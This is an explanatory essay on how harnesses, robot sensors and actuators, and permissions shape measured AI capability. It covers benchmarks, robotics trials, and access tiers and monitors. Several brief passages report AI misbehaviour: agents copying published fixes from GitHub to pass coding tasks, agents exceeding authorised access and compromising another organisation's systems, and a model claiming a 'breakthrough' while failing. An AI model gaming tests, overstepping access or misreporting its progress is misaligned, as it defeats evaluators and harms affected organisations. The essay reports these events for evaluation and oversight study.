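The advantage of special tools has shrunk as models have become better at using a shell. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects scores on SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark that OpenAI later abandoned. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 52.8% with mini-SWE-agent, which offers only a shell, and 63.2% with SWE-agent and its tools. The newer Gemini 3 Pro scored 74.2% with mini-SWE-agent and 76.2% with Google's own harness. These numbers come from different testers, so the comparison is rough.

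The controlled experiments by Fan and colleagues support the same conclusion. Ready-made tools helped models that were poor at using a shell, but models that were good at it were just as effective with the shell alone, and at much lower cost, because they could combine several operations in one command.

Liu and Han ran seven models in three harnesses, Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, and repeated runs with nothing changed. On 45 hard coding tasks, changing the harness reversed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, the same share as rerunning the same harness. Changing the model reversed 26%. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36, 37 and 36 tasks in three runs with Claude Code, 37 with mini-SWE-agent and 38 with OpenCode.

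METR, which estimates the length of tasks AI systems can complete, reached a similar result in February 2026. Critics had suspected that its simple harnesses understated what models could do, so it compared Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex with the same models in its own harnesses. One of these, ReAct, has the model take an action, look at the result and repeat. The other, Triframe, has several copies of the model propose actions and others rate them, then carries out the best.

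METR resampled the results to see how often each product came out ahead. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of samples, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result.

METR points out that people usually supervise these products, but its tests run unsupervised. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering more help, although there was no user to reply. The comparison covers only two models, and METR says its adaptations of the products were still rough.

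### Two scores on ARC-AGI-3

The harness made far more difference on ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar puzzle games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) examined why GPT-5.6 Sol had done so badly. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and removed the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. The model could therefore see its recent moves but not the reasoning behind them.

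OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of deleting old messages. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but it changed only settings that it already used in its products.

In September, ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on its semi-private games with two harnesses (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning and compacts long conversations.

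| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The scores of 62.7% and 99.9% therefore come from different reasoning settings, but the gap is almost as large at the same setting. Even with reasoning off, the Provider Adapter beat every Standard run. The model presumably had little private reasoning to preserve in that case, so a fuller record of the game probably explains much of the gain. The best Provider Adapter run also cost less than the best Standard run, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

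ARC Prize uses the Standard result to compare models because every company's model gets the same minimal interface. It also thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with that interface. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra's Standard score is 62.7%, eight times Sol's. ARC Prize now plans to publish both results for each model.

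### When the interface matters

The coding and puzzle results are compatible if the harness matters mainly when it leaves out something the model cannot replace. A good model with a shell can search and edit files by itself. Its work on a coding project also stays in the files, so it can read the code and run the tests even if it no longer has its reasons for a change. In an ARC-AGI-3 game, what the model has learned about the rules exists only in its reasoning and notes, so it is lost if the harness discards them.

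A small omission can also greatly affect one model and barely affect another. With Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, Liu and Han found that OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses on 445 coding tasks. Claude Code prompts the model to continue when a reply reaches the length limit, but OpenCode does not. 34 of OpenCode's runs ended at that limit, and 33 of them failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, however, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the 45 hard tasks.

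Token use can differ widely between harnesses even when scores are similar. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, tested two models in three harnesses on 50 tasks. Success rates differed by at most 8 points within each model, but the least efficient harness used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as the most efficient.

Training can also tie a model to one interface. Mu, Shen and Shu (2026), in *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness*, describe this with a simple equation:

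return = ceiling − mismatch

The return is the reward the model earns, minus a penalty for departing from its original behaviour. The ceiling is the best return any model could achieve with the harness, and the mismatch is the return this model loses through its poor choices. Further training changes only the mismatch, but a new harness can change both.

After a small model was trained to operate simple web pages, reversing the order of the fields in its input, which included the instructions and the state of the page, raised the mismatch from 0.015 to 0.484 and lowered the model's success rate from 85.0% to 19.2%. The ceiling remained 0.438 because the information and the best actions stayed the same.

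In another test, a new harness let the model make two clicks at once. The model did worse at first, but after further training with the new harness, it outperformed a copy given the same amount of extra training with the old one. A company that tested the model only before this training would have rejected the better interface. The model had just 2 billion weights, and large commercial models are probably less sensitive to the order of their inputs.

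### Clicking through screens

Agents can use many programs through either a programming interface (API) or the screen made for people. An API accepts requests in a fixed format, so one short script could change the due date on 300 invoices. On the screen, the agent has to look at an image, find the right field, click, type and check the result, possibly 300 times.

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests screen-based work with 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent files an expense claim by combining a tutorial, emailed receipts, bank records and an earlier report. A new email can change the requirements while the agent works.

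Tasks have 27 checkpoints on average. An agent must meet every checkpoint in a task to complete it, but earns partial credit for those it does meet. An agent that misses one of 27 equally weighted checkpoints gets 96% partial credit but no credit for completion.

| Model | Actions per step | Tasks fully completed | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Several | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | One | 18.5% | 49.3% |
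| Claude Opus 4.7 | Several | 18.2% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One | 13.9% | 49.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | Several | 13.0% | 49.5% |

Opus 4.7 completed about five more of the 108 tasks when it was allowed to take several actions per step, but its partial-credit score did not change. Opus 4.8 completed 83.5% of the much shorter tasks in an updated version of the original OSWorld.

These results are from June 2026, before the release of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI calls the world's best model for using computers.

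Agents don't always use the screen. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, APIs and files, while Opus 4.7 split its effort about equally between these and the screen. GPT-5.5 did well where the data was clearly structured, but it could miss requirements that appeared only on the screen. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) gives its agent both mouse actions and shell commands for this benchmark.

Better access would fix only some of the failures. The agents in *OSWorld 2.0* could usually click and write code well enough. They failed more often because they forgot a requirement, overlooked new information, guessed instead of asking the user, or didn't check their work.

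*From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* (2026) argues that developers should redesign software for machines, which would make tools like SWE-agent's a temporary measure. Agents could then do much less clicking, though the owner of each program would still have to grant access.

### Does the score belong to the model or the system?

People who attribute scores to models want to know what they would gain by switching models, so they need every model tested under the same conditions. A score from a company's own harness might reflect better engineering around the model, and a buyer who uses a different harness may not get the same result. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) found that, across its benchmarks, the gap between the best and worst models was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst harnesses. That ratio depends on which models and harnesses the researchers included.

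People who attribute scores to systems reply that a model never works alone. OpenAI recommends testing models with the settings its products use, and Vats and Golev want leaderboards to rank pairs of models and harnesses. Even a minimal harness may suit some models better than others.

*MedicalHarness* (2026) offers a way to measure this by dividing the variation in scores into the effects of the model, the harness, their pairing, and chance differences between runs. Scores from *MoHA* (2026), which tuned harnesses to particular models for long-video tasks, provide a small example.

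| Model | Harness tuned for GPT-5.5 | Harness tuned for Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 77.3 | 71.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 50.4 | 65.2 |

By the *MedicalHarness* method, the model accounts for 69% of the variation in these four scores, the harness for 5% and the pairing of the two for 26%. Without repeated runs, the pairing's share can't be separated from chance. Neither harness is better for both models, so it makes little sense to credit a harness with a fixed number of points. GPT-5.5 scores higher with both harnesses, but by 27 points with one and 6 with the other.

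Tuned harnesses don't always fail to transfer. *MemoHarness* (2026) developed one with GPT-5.3-Codex, and it raised the scores of all six other models tested.

Both kinds of score are useful. A researcher who wants to know whether Astra improved on Sol needs both models tested in the same harness, while a company deciding whether to use Astra needs a score from the system it would run.

### Elicitation

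Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do. It includes choosing the prompt, harness, tools, token budget and number of attempts. The best score is usually a lower bound on the model's ability, because someone else might find a better setup for the same weights. Sol's public score of 13.3% was accurate for the official harness but a poor estimate of what the model could achieve with its reasoning preserved.

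A low score in a badly chosen harness is weak evidence of inability. Suppose a model is equally likely to be capable or incapable of a task. An incapable model always fails, and a capable one fails 60% of the time in a badly chosen harness. After one failure, the chance that the model is capable is still 37.5%. In a better harness, where a capable model fails only 5% of the time, one failure lowers that chance to about 5%.

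In practice nobody knows these failure rates, so evaluators have to look for other explanations. METR changed the harness, increased the token budget and read transcripts of runs that went unexpectedly badly. In some cases its scoring software had rejected correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks. An incomplete connection between a harness and a benchmark can also lower scores. Liu and Han cite *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026), where one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a complete one.

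Tools can also make a high score misleading. In early runs by Liu and Han, agents had web access, and the DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts. The researchers discarded those runs and cut off web access. The deployed systems had solved the tasks, but the results gave little evidence of whether the models could repair the code themselves.

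## Sensors and actuators: acting in the physical world

A harness can give a model everything a robot's sensors record, but it can't supply what they miss or make a motor stronger. Changing the sensor or arm often removes these limits, but making the model more intelligent never does. Today's robots also fail at many tasks that their cameras and motors are good enough for, and roboticists disagree about how many of these failures more data can fix.

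### Two bottles and one camera

Two opaque, sealed bottles look identical. One is full of water and weighs 1 kilogram, while the other is empty and weighs 50 grams. An agent that sees them only through a camera has to say which is full.

The camera sends the same image whether the full bottle is on the left or the right. An agent's next action depends only on its history, so it will behave the same way in both cases. Guessing at random doesn't help. If the agent answers "left" with probability p and both arrangements are equally likely, it is right with probability ½p + ½(1 − p), which equals ½ for every p. Background knowledge helps only if one arrangement is more common. If people put the full bottle on the left 70% of the time, an agent that knows this can be right at most 70% of the time.

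In general, the best an agent can do is bet on the most probable state for each observation:

best possible success rate = Σ_o max_s P(s, o)

Here P(s, o) is the probability that the world is in state s and the agent observes o. Even AIXI can't exceed this bound, but a better sensor can raise it by giving different readings for states that used to look the same.

A force sensor under one of the bottles would identify it by reading either 9.8 newtons or 0.5. If the two bottles differed by only 10 grams, a single reading from a cheap sensor that is typically off by half a newton would identify the bottle correctly only 54% of the time. The average of 400 readings would be right about 98% of the time if the errors are independent. Processing can help here because the readings contain some information about the weight, whereas the camera image contains none.

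An arm can tell a full bottle from an empty one without a force sensor. If it pulls upwards with 5 newtons, the empty bottle rises and the full one stays on the table, and the camera shows which happened. Two states are therefore indistinguishable to an agent only if every sequence of actions it can take would lead to the same observations in both.

*HomeLoop* (2026), which simulates a robot working alongside household devices, reports that both models tested without the house's cameras failed a task involving a false doorbell. The robot still had its own camera and might have been able to go and look, so the failure could reflect poor use of that camera as well as the loss of the others.

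### Reach, force, precision and rate

An actuator is a part that acts on the world, such as a motor or gripper. Actuators limit a robot in at least four ways, which often interact.

The farther a robot arm reaches, the less force it can exert. Holding a 2-kilogram pan 70 centimetres from the shoulder takes about 14 newton-metres of torque, not counting the weight of the arm. A shoulder motor limited to 10 newton-metres can hold the pan at most 51 centimetres away. If the robot's base has wheels, a planner can move it closer to the stove.

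Precision matters most for tight fits. If a card has to be within 0.1 millimetres of the right position to enter a slot, and the arm's errors have a standard deviation of 1 millimetre, about 8% of attempts will succeed. An arm that can feel the edge of the slot could slide the card along until it drops in, so a better sensor can partly make up for an imprecise motor.

The rate of action limits how quickly a robot can correct itself. *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* (2026) describes a controller that outputs ten movements at a time, at a target rate of 30 per second. If the robot carries out all ten before it looks again, it is blind for a third of a second. A glass that slipped at the start would fall 54 centimetres in that time, more than halfway from a kitchen counter to the floor. (Network delays and slow on-board chips make this worse.)

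The lack of a second finger can also limit what a model can do. In *ROSWORLD* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026), models operated a computer by moving a simulated robot that presses keys and pushes a mouse. One version of the robot has a single rigid probe, which can't hold down Ctrl while it presses another key. With the probe, the models reached 80 steps that called for a key combination, but tried the combination at only four and failed each time. They looked instead for single keys that would have the same effect. With two robot hands, they tried the combination at 88 of 120 such steps and succeeded at 81. Sticky keys, an accessibility setting that lets people press the keys of a combination one after another, would remove the limit without changing the robot.

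### From images to motor commands

Most general-purpose robot controllers are now vision-language-action models, or VLAs. The controller in *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* is a version of π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence, connected to a cheap arm called the SO-101. It receives an image from above, an image from the wrist, six measurements of the joints and gripper, and an instruction in ordinary language. It outputs ten target positions for each of the five joints and the gripper, or 60 numbers, which cover the next third of a second. The controller then takes new images and repeats the process.

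To build a model that controls a robot, engineers usually start with one already trained on images and text. They then train it on robot data, most of which comes from teleoperation, where a person controls the robot remotely while a computer records the camera images and motor commands. The model learns to predict the commands from the images and an instruction describing the task.

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later model from the same company. It has a 4-billion-weight network for vision and language, and an 860-million-weight "action expert" that takes that network's internal activity as input and produces the movements. The action expert is fast because it is small.

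The action expert generates movements by flow matching, a method that starts with random numbers and adjusts them in several steps until they resemble a movement from the training data. Predicting the average movement instead could cause a collision. If half the demonstrations go around a vase on the left and half on the right, the average goes straight through it. With flow matching, different starting numbers may lead to the left or the right, but rarely to the middle.

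Ai and colleagues also trained π0.7 on failed attempts and clumsy demonstrations. People scored the quality of each one from 1 to 5 and marked the mistakes, so the model could learn what bad work looks like without imitating it. When the robot is working, its instructions can specify top quality and no mistakes. They can also include a picture of what the scene should look like a moment later, which a separate image model generates. For example, a picture can show how to grip a fridge door, which the words "open the fridge door" leave out.

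The alternative is to let a general model such as GPT-6 Astra control the robot through a harness, as Agent2Act does.

### Robots outside the laboratory

*RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent test, compared both approaches. It reports 5,699 comparisons made in September and October 2026 at 124 sites, including homes, offices, food courts and factories. At each site, an evaluator made up a task from whatever objects were there and rated its difficulty from 1 to 10. Two systems then attempted it in turn on the same robot, and the evaluator didn't know which was which. The systems were five VLAs and three general models, and none was trained for the particular task.

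The systems completed 30.7% of attempts at tasks rated 1 to 4, but only 0.4% at tasks rated 9 or 10. Nguyen and colleagues also sorted the tasks into six categories, such as picking up objects, opening and closing things, and using tools. No system succeeded more than 13% of the time in any category. These rates depend on what the evaluators chose, so they are a rough guide to everyday use.

The general models made more progress than a vision-language-action model (VLA) in 394 of 901 direct comparisons, made less in 265, and tied in 242. On average, Claude Opus 5.5 was ahead by 12 percentage points of progress and GPT-6 Astra by 11, while Grok 4.7 was 7.5 points behind.

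Success rates were much higher in a second test, in which the researchers first gave each VLA 100 demonstrations of a task, recorded at the test site with the same robot. They then ran 25 trials per task. Each robot had its own five tasks.

| Robot | Best model | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| SO-101, a cheap single arm | GR00T N1.7 | 82.4% |
| Franka, a research arm | π0.5 | 84.0% |
| YAM, a pair of arms | π0.5 | 93.6% |
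| Unitree G1, a walking humanoid | None | 0% |

On the Franka robot arm, π0.5 put a mug on a coaster in all 25 trials. It closed a laptop in only 17, though it got the lid at least nearly shut every time. Other models' results varied more from task to task. LingBot-VLA v2 always opened the drawer but never got the marker into its holder. MolmoAct2 got the marker into its holder in 88% of trials but never opened the drawer.

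Doing well on tasks immediately also did not guarantee doing well after training. MolmoAct2 was the best VLA in all six categories of the first test, but after training it averaged 54.4% on the Franka, 30 points behind π0.5.

Companies report better results in homes. According to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), the robot maker Figure AI claims that its robots completed 56% of whole tasks in 30 unfamiliar homes, counting any attempt that needed a safety intervention as a failure. Figure ran the test itself, so it presumably chose the tasks. Another company, 1X, sells a humanoid called NEO, which its staff supervise remotely when it can't yet do a chore alone.

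### Language models as planners

A robot can fail because of a bad plan or bad execution, so some researchers test planning separately. In *Butter-Bench*, Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) put language models in charge of a simple wheeled robot that needs no VLA for fine movements. The tasks covered search, navigation, visual understanding and dealing with people. DIGITIMES lists GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro among the six models, and mentions failures such as misjudging terrain, falling down stairs and not recognising that the robot has wheels. People did better than the models. Andon Labs, the company behind the test, concluded that language models show very little practical intelligence in this setting.

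Those models are now more than a year old. A newer paper, *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), tested ten models on 157 planning tasks and 182 manipulation tasks drawn from existing benchmarks. In the planning tasks, the model combines ready-made operations, for instance to heat an object and put it somewhere. In the manipulation tasks, it controls an arm and gripper.

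| Model | Planning | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 80.3% | 41.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 70.1% | 44.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48.4% | 47.8% |
| Qwen-Max | 36.9% | 9.3% |

Qwen-Max did almost as well as Astra on questions about spatial relations (68.9% against 69.4%), so better vision doesn't explain Astra's lead in planning. In the failed runs, models often completed the first few steps and then lost hold of an object, put it in the wrong place, or stopped too early. One model issued a command to place an object on the outer fixture of a basin instead of in the basin. Most of these tasks ran in software, so the results are weak evidence of success rates in a real kitchen.

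### Moravec's paradox

In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was easier to make a computer play checkers as well as an adult than to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He attributed this to evolution, which had refined seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent. People find the older skills effortless, so they underestimate how much computation those skills need.

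Ma and colleagues' experiment tests this well because the goals and scoring stay the same. They gave five models 40 desktop tasks, such as editing documents and changing settings. When the models could send mouse and keyboard commands directly, each completed between 31 and 39. When they had to work through the robot, GPT-6 Astra completed 23 with the probe and 28 with the hands. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 11 with the probe but only 3 with the more dexterous hands. Two other models completed none with either.

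The robots mostly failed at pressing keys. Between 27% and 70% of intended presses, depending on the model, didn't register. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3-Flash also hit many keys by accident with the arm or the shaft of the probe. In one run, GLM-5.3-Flash reported a "breakthrough" in controlling the arm while its forearm lay on the keyboard and pressed keys 35 times.

The simulation made the tasks easier in one respect, because it paused while the models were thinking. Allowing more replies wouldn't have helped much. Most failed runs used all 100 replies allowed, but the great majority of those made no new progress in the last 20. However, Ma and colleagues chose tasks on which models already did well in software, which makes a large drop more likely.

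Moravec's observation therefore still fits the handling of objects, but it fits his other examples less well. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes rapid progress in general-purpose perception and planning, but slower progress in manipulation. Walking has also become much easier. *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (Goldberg, 2025) notes that robots can learn to walk, fly and even do backflips in simulation. If evolutionary age determined difficulty, walking should have been at least as hard as using a computer mouse. The supply of training data probably explains the pattern better than evolutionary age does.

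### The 100,000-year gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the data used to train a large vision-language model. Robots need video paired with motor commands, and in August 2025 the largest such dataset from teleoperation held about one year of data. At that rate, he says, a general-purpose robot would be 100,000 years away.

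Simulation can't easily fill the gap for manipulation. Whether a gripper carries a glass or drops it depends on friction, tiny deformations, and exactly where the surfaces touch, and a simulation error of less than a millimetre can change the outcome. Robots trained in simulation often work there but fail on real objects, a problem roboticists call the sim-to-real gap.

YouTube alone holds about 35,000 years of video, but it is very hard to recover precise three-dimensional finger movements from a flat image, and harder still to recover force. A person who tightens a jar lid gently may look the same on film as one who tightens it hard, so no learner could work out the force from the video alone, though a robot could still discover it afterwards by trying.

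Goldberg proposes using traditional engineering to put robots to work on narrower jobs and letting them collect data as they go. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, gathered 22 years of data in four years by sorting more than 100 million packages. Its machines drop a package a few times an hour, and people step in. He accepts that learning from data will eventually produce general-purpose robots, so he disagrees with its advocates mainly about when.

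The gap has already narrowed. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a VLA trained on over 100,000 hours of real-world robot data, or about 11 years. Goldberg's target is almost 9,000 times larger. If the largest dataset kept growing tenfold each year, it would reach the target in about four years, but two data points are too few to establish a trend.

The target may also be too high. A VLA starts from a network that has already learned from the internet's text and images, so robot data only has to teach it how to move. In the *RoboColosseum* trials, 100 demonstrations per task were enough for π0.5 to do well at most tasks with fixed arms. If each demonstration took 30 seconds, that is 50 minutes per task, and 10,000 tasks would need less than a year of data. But those demonstrations came from the same robot and site as the test, and every home is different. *RoboCasa-Shift* (2026) found that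 turning the camera cut one VLA's successes in a simulated kitchen from 59 to 44 out of 80.

### Touch

Rodney Brooks, who has built robots for decades and co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, thinks most companies are collecting the wrong data for teaching robots dexterity. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he argues that machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text because people had already found ways to record and transmit them, which nobody has done for touch. He criticizes Figure and Tesla for training humanoids largely on videos of people's hands.

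The human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, with around 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Brooks describes two films from a Swedish laboratory in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it. This normally takes her seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbles repeatedly and takes four times as long. She still lights the match, using her eyes, the feeling in the rest of her hand and a lifetime of practice, so the films show that fingertip touch makes the task much easier but not that it is essential.

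Brooks's case is strongest when a camera would show a problem too late. A firm grip and one that is about to slip can look identical until the object moves. For slower work with soft or sturdy objects, vision may be enough. π0.7 receives only camera images and joint positions, and Ai and colleagues report that it can fold laundry, peel vegetables and make espresso without extra training for those tasks. They also report that a robot whose own training data included no laundry folding folded a T-shirt as well as expert human operators did on their first attempts with it. This result is the best evidence for training on varied data from many robots and from human video, though it comes from the company that sells the approach.

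Others expect scale to overcome both problems. The Robot Report counts Elon Musk and Jensen Huang among technology leaders who believe humanoids will be able to do surgery or factory work within a few years. In March 2025 Huang called it "a few-years-away problem", according to Scientific American. Brooks wrote six months later that even minimally dexterous humanoids were more than ten years from profitable use. He has an interest too, since his current company makes warehouse robots on wheels. Neither deadline has passed, but the humanoid's score of zero after 100 demonstrations per task makes Huang's timetable look optimistic, at least for humanoids.

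One way to get more robot data is to have general models collect it. *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* trained its controller on both human demonstrations and demonstrations that a system generated by itself. If this works at scale, the supply of data would depend less on how many people are willing to demonstrate tasks by remote control.

### Whether general intelligence needs a body

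Some researchers go further and claim that a system without a body can't be generally intelligent. The idea dates back to the beginnings of the field. As Brooks recounts, Alan Turing wrote in 1948 that a sure way to build an intelligent machine would be to replace every part of a person with machinery. He added that the machine would have to roam the countryside to find things out for itself. He considered this impractical at the time.

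Those who hold this view may mean that a system needs a body to *learn*. On this account, a word like "heavy" gets its meaning from lifting things, so a system that has only read about weight doesn't really understand it. Language models have made this harder to defend. Brooks admits that nearly everyone, including him, had expected machines to need experience of the world before they could use language so well. The *RoboColosseum* results also count against the claim, because general models did as well as VLAs trained on large amounts of robot data. Their low success rates are still consistent with a weaker version, in which a system can get a rough understanding of the physical world from reading but needs practice to make it precise.

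The claim may instead be that a system needs a body to *act*, since many tasks are physical. (Some definitions of AGI leave those tasks out.) The usual objection is that a system can act through instruments or people, as AIXI could when it used its lamp to ask for the cup. A language model could ask someone which of the two bottles is heavier, send instructions to an automated laboratory, or read data from a telescope, which gives it senses no human body has.

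This works well when the task is slow and easy to describe. Asking a person takes several seconds, which is fine for the bottles but too slow for a slipping glass. Much manual skill is also hard to put into words, so the helper must already have it. A model can get an operation done by directing a surgeon, but the surgeon supplies the dexterity, so the capability belongs to the two together. Remote operators also supply skill for NEO, though in that case the machine provides the body.

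For physical tasks, a system needs access to the right observations and actions, fast and precise enough for the job. Having its own body is one way to get this access. A system that relies on people to act for it is also limited to what they agree to do. Genewein and colleagues say in a footnote that the form and scale of an AI system's interfaces with the world will matter greatly, but they leave progress in robotics out of their forecasts.

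## Permissions and institutions: what a system may do

A deployed system may have the sensors, tools and software for a task and still lack permission to do it. Companies and governments set these permissions and can change them without touching the model or its hardware. In tests that Anthropic published in October 2026, the same model completed none of 50 trials at one level of access and 34 at another.

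### What a system could do and what it can do now

*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir et al., 2023) uses a system's affordances, meaning its opportunities to act, to distinguish three senses of "capability".

- Absolute capabilities are everything a system could do with any affordances one might imagine giving it. A chatbot model saved on a disk, with no computer running it, still has the absolute capability to hold a conversation.
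- Contextual capabilities are what a system can do right now with the affordances it has. The model on the disk can't hold a conversation, and a model that knows how to browse the web can't do so without an internet connection.
- Reachable capabilities also include what a system could do with affordances it could obtain from its present position. GPT-4 might fail to add two six-digit numbers, but with a web browser it could find an online calculator.

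Training and access can therefore change separately. A network training on a fixed collection of text may gain much absolute capability while all it can do is predict the next token. Connecting a finished model to the internet leaves its weights unchanged but lets it do much more. For this reason, Sharkey and colleagues recommend an audit before any decision that expands a system's affordances, including a wider release.

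The line between contextual and reachable capabilities isn't sharp. If GPT-4 already has a browser, opening a calculator takes one or two ordinary actions, so one could equally say it can do the sum now. The difference is clearer when the affordance belongs to someone else. If an assistant can't pay an invoice but can email the bookkeeper, it can get the invoice paid only if the bookkeeper agrees.

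What a system can do also differs from what it tends to do, which Sharkey and colleagues call its propensities. GPT-3.5 usually refused to write harmful content, but people who got around its training showed that it could.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) points out that when a task requires an affordance, the people in charge can still use permissions to limit what the system does with it. For example, a purchasing agent needs a web browser, but they can restrict the browser to the sites of approved suppliers.

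### Accounts, credentials and approval

Most permissions for AI agents rely on access controls that companies already used for employees and ordinary programs. When an agent tries to read a file or pay a bill, its harness sends a request to the program that holds the file or the money. The request includes a credential, such as a password or a long secret code, which identifies an account. The program looks up what that account may do, then carries out the request or rejects it. This check happens outside the model, so it works equally well whether the model has misread an invoice or followed a misleading instruction in an email.

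A scoped credential permits only certain actions on certain data, often for a limited time. It might let an agent read March's invoices until Friday and do nothing else. Security engineers recommend the principle of least privilege, which means giving each account only the access its job requires. Under this principle, an agent that writes the company newsletter would not have access to payroll data.

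An isolated environment, or sandbox, is a separate computer or a closed-off part of one, with copies of the files the agent needs and little or no network access. If the agent deletes every file in its sandbox, the originals remain intact. But isolation also prevents useful work, since an agent without network access can't order a part or check today's price.

Human approval is slower but can account for circumstances that no one foresaw when writing the rules. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a monitor that checks GPT-6 Astra's reasoning and actions and interrupts those that may be unauthorised. In ChatGPT or Codex, the user may then be able to review the action and continue. When a program uses the model through the API, the task stops without this option. OpenAI warns that the monitor will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, especially long tasks, so the same model could finish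 a job in one product but not in another.

An instruction in the prompt, such as "never change the accounts", is a weaker kind of permission because no other program enforces it, though the model will usually follow it. Technical controls can fail too, so permissions do not physically limit what a system can do. In 2026 some agents exceeded the access their developers had authorised, and OpenAI has confirmed that its agents compromised another organisation's systems.

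### An assistant in the accounts department

Suppose a company receives 1,000 invoices a month and connects an AI assistant to its bookkeeping software. The assistant matches 99.5% of the invoices to the right order, so it makes about five mistakes a month.

At first the system has read-only access. It can compare records, detect that a supplier has charged twice for the same delivery, and draft a list of payments. If it tries to make a payment, the software rejects the request. A bookkeeper checks each item on the list and enters it, which takes three minutes per invoice, or 50 hours a month.

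The company then grants write access, so the assistant can make payments. Its weights and accuracy don't change, but a mistake that used to produce a bad suggestion now sends money to the wrong place. The company could compromise by requiring a person to approve any payment above €2,000. If 60 invoices a month exceed that amount and mistakes are equally common at all sizes, the three arrangements compare as follows.

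| Access | Payments a person checks | Bookkeeper's time | Mistakes that nobody checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | 1,000 | 50 hours | 0 |
| Write, with approval above €2,000 | 60 | 3 hours | 4.7 |
| Write, without approval | 0 | 0 hours | 5 |

The approval rule catches few mistakes, but it limits the cost of each one it misses to €2,000. A fault that affected every invoice could still cost far more, because the assistant can send out up to €1.88 million a month without anyone's approval. The company would be wise to set a daily limit as well and check the totals each morning.

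"Write access" also covers actions with very different risks. Paying one invoice affects one payment, but changing a supplier's bank details redirects every later payment to that supplier. Under least privilege, the assistant's account would allow it to pay invoices but not to change bank details.

Even read-only access can be harmful. The accounts probably contain salaries, and an assistant that can read the accounts and also send email outside the company could disclose those salaries. Whoever sets the permissions has to consider them together.

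### One model, several releases

When AI companies release a model, they decide what it may do and who may use it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two configurations with "identical model weights". Anyone can use Fable, whose safeguards block certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards, and only people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted can use it directly.

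Customers also have a third way to use the same weights. Claude Security, a product for Anthropic's business customers, uses Mythos to scan their code for weaknesses and suggest repairs for a person to review. A business can therefore benefit from what Mythos finds without being able to instruct it freely.

Anthropic enforces these differences partly with classifiers, separate programs that screen exchanges with the model. It says Fable's classifiers will block some harmless requests because it chose a wider safety margin for a more capable model.

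Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (October 2026) announced three levels of access for security professionals. Defense Access is for teams that protect their own systems and for some individual researchers. Red Team Access is for organisations that stage authorised attacks to find weaknesses, and individuals can't apply. Specialized Access, for work on systems such as power grids and flight controls, has the fewest blocks, and Anthropic and the US government review its applicants together.

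Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) gives results for Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of multistage cyber operations. The model made five attempts at each of ten challenges under different safeguards.

| Access | Attempts that met a block | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|
| General | 50 | 0 |
| Defense | 46 | 4 |
| Red Team | 0 | 34 |

Someone who tested only the general release would correctly conclude that the system can't do any of this, but that conclusion wouldn't hold for the model. No safeguard interrupted the 16 failed attempts under Red Team Access, so they reflect limits of the model or its harness, or bad luck. The test consists largely of the staged attacks that Defense Access isn't meant to cover, so four successes out of 50 is a poor measure of how useful that level is to defenders. The figures are also Anthropic's own.

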